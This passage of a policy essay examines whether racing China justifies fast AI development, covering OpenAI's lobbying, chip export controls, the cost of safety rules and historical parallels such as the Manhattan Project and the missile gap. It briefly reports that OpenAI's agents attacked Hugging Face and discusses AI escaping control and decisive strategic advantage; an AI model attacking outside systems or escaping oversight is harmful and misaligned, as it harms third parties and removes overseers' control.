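| Tax credits, loans and faster permits for data centres and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that the CCP supports |
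| Faster government purchases of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and army |

DeepSeek's R1 model, released two months earlier, was about as good as several American ones, and OpenAI reasonably inferred that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". This evidence gives weaker support to OpenAI's individual requests. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". It did not estimate how much worse its models would become, or consider paying for all the works it used, although it already had licences from the Associated Press and News Corp. Licensing everything would be expensive and perhaps impractical, but the last-resort premise requires some reason for ruling it out.

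OpenAI would probably have asked for most of the same things if China had no AI industry. Only the controls on exports to China depend on China being a rival. Any developer would like free training data, cheap electricity, more government customers and fewer state laws. Just Security found in its review of submissions that many commenters worried about a patchwork of state laws. The Business Roundtable, a lobbying group for the heads of large companies in many industries, also raised the issue.

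OpenAI's view of regulation also changed. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that by March 2025 the company was citing China as a reason to escape state AI bills. DeepSeek's progress may explain part of the change, but China was already a serious competitor in 2023.

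In the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, China also came up as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, quotes a speaker who cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Opponents of regulation could therefore argue that America must not copy China's rules, or that America must not have rules because China had none. These two descriptions of China contradict each other. The Chinese government regulates its AI companies heavily in some respects, especially over political content, and much less in others.

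The Action Plan of July 2025 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted, including faster data centre construction, more government purchasing and pressure against state regulation, but it did not address copyright. Others had asked for the same measures, so they cannot be credited to OpenAI alone. In May 2025 the House voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

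### Money for elections

In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that raised over $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Transformer, Leading the Future supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs and also funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive has said that a rush into different state laws would help China surge ahead.

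Super PACs don't need to offer evidence about China, and the phrase "enable China" is so broad that it could apply to almost any law the donors dislike. Brockman's role is awkward because, by one account, he discussed a bidding war that might include China, though he may have changed his mind in the eight years since.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The effect of the donations so far is hard to judge. New York enacted its own law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, four months after Leading the Future began raising money.

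### For and against selling chips

Both sides of the dispute over chip sales point to how weak China's own chips are. In June 2026 the Hudson Institute published congressional testimony calling computing power "China's principal chokepoint". It put production in 2026 at about 6.89 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's B300, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. The testimony used this gap to argue for stricter enforcement of export controls. An article in The Fulcrum defends sales of Nvidia's H200, partly because it has six times the power of the best chip available in China. It argues that selling the H200 under strict conditions would hold back Chinese competitors while America kept its best chips for itself and its allies.

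So the same weakness can be a reason for or against selling, and people who want America to stay ahead can support whichever policy suits their business.

Companies' positions on export controls often match their commercial interests. Nvidia, which has called the controls "misguided", makes money by selling chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit if they had fewer chips. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the weakening of support for the controls partly to American technology companies that had reached the limits of their earnings at home and wanted foreign markets. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Congress, the White House and the chip industry were in a three-way standoff over the controls.

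David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, used the China argument against safety regulation but also wanted looser chip controls. He said that DeepSeek's success proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's order on AI, which he thought had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same to its own. He also agreed with Nvidia that Chinese AI should run on American chips. These positions are consistent if chip sales keep China dependent on them. If they don't, he was opposing a small burden on American companies while supporting a much larger benefit to Chinese ones.

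### Sincerity and profit

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that many prominent promoters of the race story "stand to benefit from it directly". He also thinks the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. That would explain why a company wants to move fast whatever China does, and why it would rather cite China than its American rivals when talking to a senator.

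But a company's claims can be true even if it profits from them. Planters wanted New Guinea for its labour, yet the warning that the Germans would come was correct. People can also profit from beliefs they sincerely hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his warnings about China in 2024 and then started a hedge fund. According to Transformer, the fund manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Anyone who expected AGI within a few years would have been tempted to buy the same shares.

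Accepting a loss is better evidence of sincerity. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which Amodei later said had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. A writer for NonZero Newsletter says both Altman and Amodei use China in their lobbying, but considers Amodei's views "more genuinely ideological, and less opportunistic". The record supports this, though it does not show whether Amodei is right. Sincere people may hold on to a mistaken fear longer than opportunists, who can drop it when it stops being useful. Anthropic also gains from a reputation for principle, and the revenue it gave up was small compared with what it hoped to earn elsewhere.

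### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would make the country that tries it safer. For that to work, he thinks three things would have to be true:

1. The speed gained must produce a lasting lead.
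2. Safety rules must slow innovation substantially.
3. The lead must improve national security by more than the missing rules harm it.

Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the American and Chinese electric carmakers. On the third, he thinks deregulation would make disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, then spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually leave countries with AGI they cannot control. If every country reasons this way, they all drop their safeguards and none is safer, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation". He thinks the case for deregulation survives because companies prefer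 freedom to accountability and politicians prefer a simple story.

His third point is the strongest, because a dangerous American model could harm Americans whether or not China is behind. The other two are weaker. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors. Subsidies helped BYD at least as much as environmental standards did, and rules can help or hurt an industry depending on what they require.

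Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. Abiri thinks a lead is too fragile to be worth the sacrifice, whereas the blogger thinks the American lead is so large that safety rules could hardly affect it. He supports such rules and calculates their cost roughly as follows.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and similar proposals mostly require large companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit groups that do such tests, cost an estimated $5 million and $15 million a year to run. If a large company had to spend $25 million on testing, that would add a thousandth or less to the $25–75 billion that one commentator expected GPT-6's training to cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would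 make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules. If America could otherwise train a model ten times bigger than China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times bigger after spending this 2% on safety.

He treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a doubling is worth about four to seven months, and a 2% rise in costs would shorten the lead by three to six days. Chip sales threaten that lead much more. He cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that allowing them could cut the American advantage in new compute from between 10 and 30 times to about twice, which would be worth only four to seven months.

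His result depends on how much training costs. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train and the safety work still costs $250 million, the work adds 25% to the cost and would shorten the lead by five to ten weeks. That loss is no longer trivial, though chip sales might shorten the lead by much more. In practice, companies could spread the expense over several models.

Delay is harder to fit into this calculation. If America is six months ahead and a law makes companies wait two months for approval before releasing a model, America loses a third of its lead in released models, however much compute it has. The companies could keep training the next model while they waited, so they would lose less in research than in sales and military use. Rules on users of AI, such as schools and employers, might also slow adoption, which is where the blog's author thinks China is most likely to win. He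 gives Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI as an example. He also thinks some safety rules would help America against China, because they require companies to protect their models from theft.

By autumn 2026, some company leaders had accepted delays well beyond anything in SB 53. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026) that companies would now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", which sets no fixed limit on the delay. Eighteen months earlier, his company had told the White House that state laws on frontier safety could undermine America's lead. Chinese laboratories were still only months behind, so the attack seems to have changed his mind. This is some evidence that he does not hold to the China argument unconditionally. It also makes OpenAI's warning about laws like SB 1047 look exaggerated,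 unless a delay that a company chooses somehow harms America's lead less than one that a law requires.

A defender could say that it does, because a company can end a voluntary delay as soon as China gets too close. But the company would then be judging both the danger of its own model and the strength of its rival, and it has money at stake in both judgments. OpenAI also had other reasons to sound cautious in September. It was facing scrutiny over the attack, and companies already in the lead may not mind if everyone slows down.

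Officials have been slower to separate safety from competition with China. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Members of Congress will hear the same objection to the frontier AI bills now before them. They should ask anyone who raises it how many weeks of delay the bill would cause, and whether that person also supports selling chips to China.

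## How a lead in AI differs from a claim to territory

The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. One of her parallels is the forestalling argument. Empires "justified their quest for power by the need to compete with other empires", she writes in a passage quoted in the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*. She told The Intercept that each AI company presents itself as a good empire that must beat an evil one. OpenAI first cast Google as the evil empire, and Silicon Valley now mostly casts China in that role. Her other parallels are that the companies take resources that aren't theirs, underpay workers and control research on their own products.

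Hao has good evidence about OpenAI and its contractors. According to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), she interviewed about 260 people, some 90 of them from OpenAI. Another interviewee, Mophat Okinyi, worked in Kenya on a team that sorted sexual texts, with a quota of 15,000 items a month, so that OpenAI could filter such material out of its products. Hao puts the pay for this work at $2 an hour.

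Her claims about empires and China are less well supported. She tells Hendrix that the British called themselves better than the Dutch, and the French called themselves better than the British, but gives no example. There are examples, such as Consul Hewett's reported warning to the Duala about German rule. She treats the companies' talk of China mainly as a way to remove political obstacles, but an argument can do that and still be true. She also told Kuo, in *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, that there was no evidence for either the hopes or the fears about AGI, and she called the risk of AI escaping human control "completely theoretical" the year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

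In *Too early to tell*, Dessewffy admires Hao's reporting but points out that she never seriously assesses whether AGI is possible. He finds her history sketchy because its only explicit parallel is the British East India Company. That company had its own army and taxed millions of Indians, whereas OpenAI has no army and no subjects. He also argues that AI companies exploit existing inequalities rather than creating them. Another problem is that the word "empire" covers very different rulers. The Basotho had to choose between Britain and the Orange Free State, and knowing that both were colonisers would not have helped them choose.

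### Models do not keep rivals out

When Queensland claimed New Guinea for Britain, German bankers shelved their plans for as long as they thought the claim might stand. By contrast, Alibaba and DeepSeek can still finish their own models after an American company finishes one. This difference between AI and land weakens the forestalling argument more than any other, because annexation worked mainly by closing a territory to rivals.

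The earlier inequality assumed that acting first kept the rival out completely. For AI it needs another term. Let U be the harm our own AI does, through accidents or misuse, and let p be the chance that the rival builds the same AI if we hold back, doing harm R. Let s be the chance that the rival builds it even though we built it first, and D the harm it then does. Building first is better only if

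p × R > U + s × D.

Suppose that if we don't build the AI, a rival has a 90% chance of building it and would do 100 units of harm with it. The expected harm from not building is then 90 units. If building first kept the rival from building it, building would be worthwhile as long as our own AI did less than 90 units of harm. If the rival is just as likely to build the AI anyway and does just as much harm with it, building first is worse than not building if our own AI does any harm at all. If having our own AI halves the harm the rival can do, building first is worthwhile only if our own AI does less than 45 units of harm.

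A reduction like that is possible. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first so they could repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. This is a good reason to have such a model a few months early, if people spend those months on repairs.

Chips are more like land than models are, because a chip in an American data centre cannot also be in a Chinese one. The argument that "if we do not, a worse power will" therefore supports withholding chips from China more strongly than it supports building models faster.

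A rival can also copy a model, by distillation or by stealing its weights, whereas it could not copy a territory such as New Guinea. Building a more capable model gives Chinese companies something better to copy, so it can bring forward the Chinese model it was meant to forestall. This weakens the case for building quickly. It also strengthens the case for guarding a model's weights, which protects a lead without anyone having to build faster.

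A lead in AI also doesn't last as long as a claim to territory. Britain could hold a colony for decades with a small garrison, but an AI company has to win its lead again with every generation of models. So anyone who accepts the forestalling argument this year will be asked to accept it again next year for a more dangerous model.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began with a forestalling argument in which Google was the worse power. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on the merits of his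 complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The founders had some reason to expect that Google would try to build AGI, because it owned DeepMind, a London laboratory with that stated aim. In February 2016 Musk said that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Someone who applies that rule to a dangerous technology will race more often than the facts justify, though it may be good advice for a car company.

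The emails offer less support for the idea that Google would be a worse owner of AGI. Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" but did not explain where he had seen it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2017 email to Musk from two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that Musk feared DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They also told Musk that the control he wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator too.

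Altman did consider a milder step, a public letter on AI regulation. In June 2015 he suggested releasing it only after the laboratory was under way, because he thought more people would then support it. He also planned some restraint inside OpenAI. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, he promised bylaws that would require the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

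OpenAI's arrival did not stop DeepMind, and the competition for researchers and money began before OpenAI had built anything. On the day of the launch, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits. OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

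At first OpenAI's founders hoped that sharing their research would make it unnecessary to shut others out. Brockman thought that if many people had similarly capable AI, they could keep any one bad actor in check. In January 2016 an outsider, whose name is redacted in the court records, warned Musk that this openness might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup". From then on, the plan depended on OpenAI being more trustworthy than Google.

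Hao argues that DeepMind wanted AGI without treating it as a race, and that OpenAI turned it into one by using ever more data and computing power. The best evidence for this is from 2022, when Google had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT but had not released it to the general public. Ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google announced a public chatbot of its own. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, so Google might have released a chatbot within a few years anyway, but OpenAI almost certainly made it do so sooner.

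### Anthropic's answer

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic because they wanted to develop AI with more attention to safety. Google and OpenAI both stayed in the field, so three laboratories were now competing for researchers, chips and customers. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had started their laboratories partly because they did not trust an earlier one to develop advanced AI first.

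Anthropic's founders argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it, so it is better if some frontier companies care about safety. They also argue that researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers, and that a successful company can set standards that others feel pressure to match, which they call a race to the top.

They have some evidence. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back partly to avoid speeding up competition. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. But Anthropic has also advanced the frontier. It built Mythos Preview, its own example of a model that would have been dangerous in Chinese hands.

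Safety work is often hard to separate from general progress in AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together developed a way to train AI on human judgments of its behaviour. The method later made chatbots both less likely to give harmful answers and useful enough to sell to millions of people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that three laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. A more careful fourth laboratory, with a 2% chance, raises the total to 16.0%. If it could keep one of the others out, the total would instead fall to 11.6%. Because it can't, it has to make the others safer, and the total returns to 14.3% only if its example cuts their risk to about 4.4% each.

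So Anthropic's case depends on its influence over its competitors, and being more careful than they are is not enough. Both companies probably sped up the field. Anthropic may also have made it safer, because the published policies are a real change, but nobody can say whether those policies reduced the danger as much as adding another strong competitor increased it.

### Losing control, dominating everyone and the countries outside the race

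Colonies rebelled, as the Basotho did against the Cape, but the Basotho were defending their own land, not trying to conquer the Cape. An AI that escaped its developer's control could harm the developer, the rival and everyone else, whatever country it came from. This risk weakens the case for hurrying. It would strengthen that case only if the rival were much more careless and building first prevented the rival from building its own AI, which it usually does not.

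A decisive strategic advantage would strengthen the forestalling argument, because a country that could dominate all the others could also stop them from building AI of their own, much as a claim to territory kept rivals out. A rival with that power would be far more dangerous than a German colony in New Guinea. But if the United States won that power, nobody could restrain it either, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how few limits an American government may accept.

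Higher stakes lower the threshold for acting only if they make the rival's domination worse by a larger factor than our own. In the original inequality, p must exceed U / R. If R rises from 100 to 1,000 and U rises from 20 to 200, p must still exceed 20%. Higher stakes also make it more worthwhile to find out whether the rival is really coming, and to try for an agreement first.

A lead in AI also affects every other country, whereas an annexation mostly affected the people of one territory and their neighbours. This supports the argument if China would use a lead much worse than America, because more people could suffer. But the race already burdens some of them. In Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, residents fought a Google data centre that would have drawn on their drinking water during a drought. Hao first wrote that it would use more than 1,000 times as much water as they did, but later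 corrected this because a government document had mistakenly given the town's water use in litres instead of cubic metres. On the corrected figures, the data centre could still have used more water than the town's whole population. Dessewffy writes that local resistance eventually led to the project's rejection. The residents have no comparable way to refuse an AI race between the United States and China.

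### The German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had much better evidence of a dangerous rival than OpenAI's founders did. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In April 1939 the German government began a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports, according to *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014). That August Albert Einstein signed a warning letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. Scientists later told Roosevelt that Germany might be as much as two years ahead. Many of them had fled the Nazis, so they had first-hand reason to fear how Hitler would use such a weapon.

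In June 1942 the German government decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Its physicists and armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) says the American scientists were still right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. A German bomb was possible, and nobody could have negotiated with Hitler about it.

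The Allies also held Germany back by attacking its supply of heavy water, which it used for reactor research. Norwegian saboteurs blew up equipment at the Norsk Hydro plant, which produced the heavy water. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes a judgment that the raid slowed the German effort without ending it. Export controls on chips work in a similar way.

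In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was far behind in reactor research. The first American test was still eight months away. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted the finding by early December but tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working, according to his biographer Stan Norris in a comment on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012).

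The physicist Joseph Rotblat left that month, but hardly anyone else did. He said he had joined only because of the Germans, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the news that they had given up their bomb project the final straw. Wellerstein reports, however, that another biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the British partly pushed Rotblat out because he was still a Polish citizen and Groves distrusted foreigners on the project.

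By then the project's aim had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, so some scientists who objected in 1945 had changed their minds less than it seemed. The United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders could give reasons for continuing the project that had nothing to do with Germany. But those reasons needed their own defence, because the fear of a Nazi bomb, which had justified building a deterrent, could not justify destroying Hiroshima.

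The Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. American experts had thought 1953 the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to the historian Vince Houghton, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, using a design its spies had taken from the project. For the four years before that test, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it could not make Stalin do what it wanted, and he blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, partly because it had few bombs and partly because its leaders were unwilling to start another war. Advanced AI might be easier to use, but people who expect a lead of a year or two to be decisive should explain why a four-year monopoly on atomic bombs was not.

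In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb might have come about ten years later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would have had a better chance. That is speculative, and Stalin's successors might also have refused inspections. The stronger point is that the scientists had the least influence once they learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. In 1939 they could choose whether to start, but by the end of 1944 the government had the factories, a new target and enough people willing to finish the work.

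### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground. They expected this "missile gap" to be most dangerous around 1961.

| Source and date | Soviet ICBM strength |
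|---|---|
| American estimate, December 1957 | 500 possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| American estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| American estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |
| What American intelligence had found by October 1963 | Four launchers for the first type of ICBM, all at one site |

The first three figures are from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the last is from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later put the American force in 1961 at about forty, a ten-to-one advantage over the Soviet Union.

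American analysts had good evidence from Soviet tests about how well the missile worked, but almost none about how many the factories were making. They could not see most of the country, so they reasonably decided that there could be missile bases they had no evidence of. But they then estimated the number of missiles from what they thought the Soviet Union could build and would want. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

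Interests may have affected the estimates too. The Air Force, which ran the American ICBMs, often gave higher Soviet numbers than the CIA, while the Army often gave lower ones. By September 1961, new evidence had brought the official estimate down to 10–25, but the Air Force's intelligence chief still put the Soviet force that summer at about 50 and expected it to reach about 250 by mid-1963, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

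The danger was real. In 1961 the Soviet Union had 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of western Europe, and by October 1963 it had 105–120 operational ICBM launchers. Belfield thinks the American rush brought forward the spread of ICBMs by about five years. That seems to blame the Americans too much. American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had decided in about 1958 to build few of its clumsy first missiles and concentrate on a better type, so it was going to build more ICBMs in any case. The United States was wrong about the timing, which led it to hurry in the years when it had the most time.

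Satellite photographs helped to correct the error, at far less expense than a missile force. They would be less useful for AI, because they can show a data centre but not what is being trained there or how good the result is. The Bulletin article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and frighten others into chasing it. Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress, as American experts did with the Soviet bomb, so dismissing every alarm would be no safer than believing them all.

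Even a treaty may not calm such fears if neither side can check what the other is doing. Belfield recalls that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, assumed that the United States would cheat, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but the convention had no inspectors who could have confirmed this to the Soviets or revealed the Soviet programme to the Americans.
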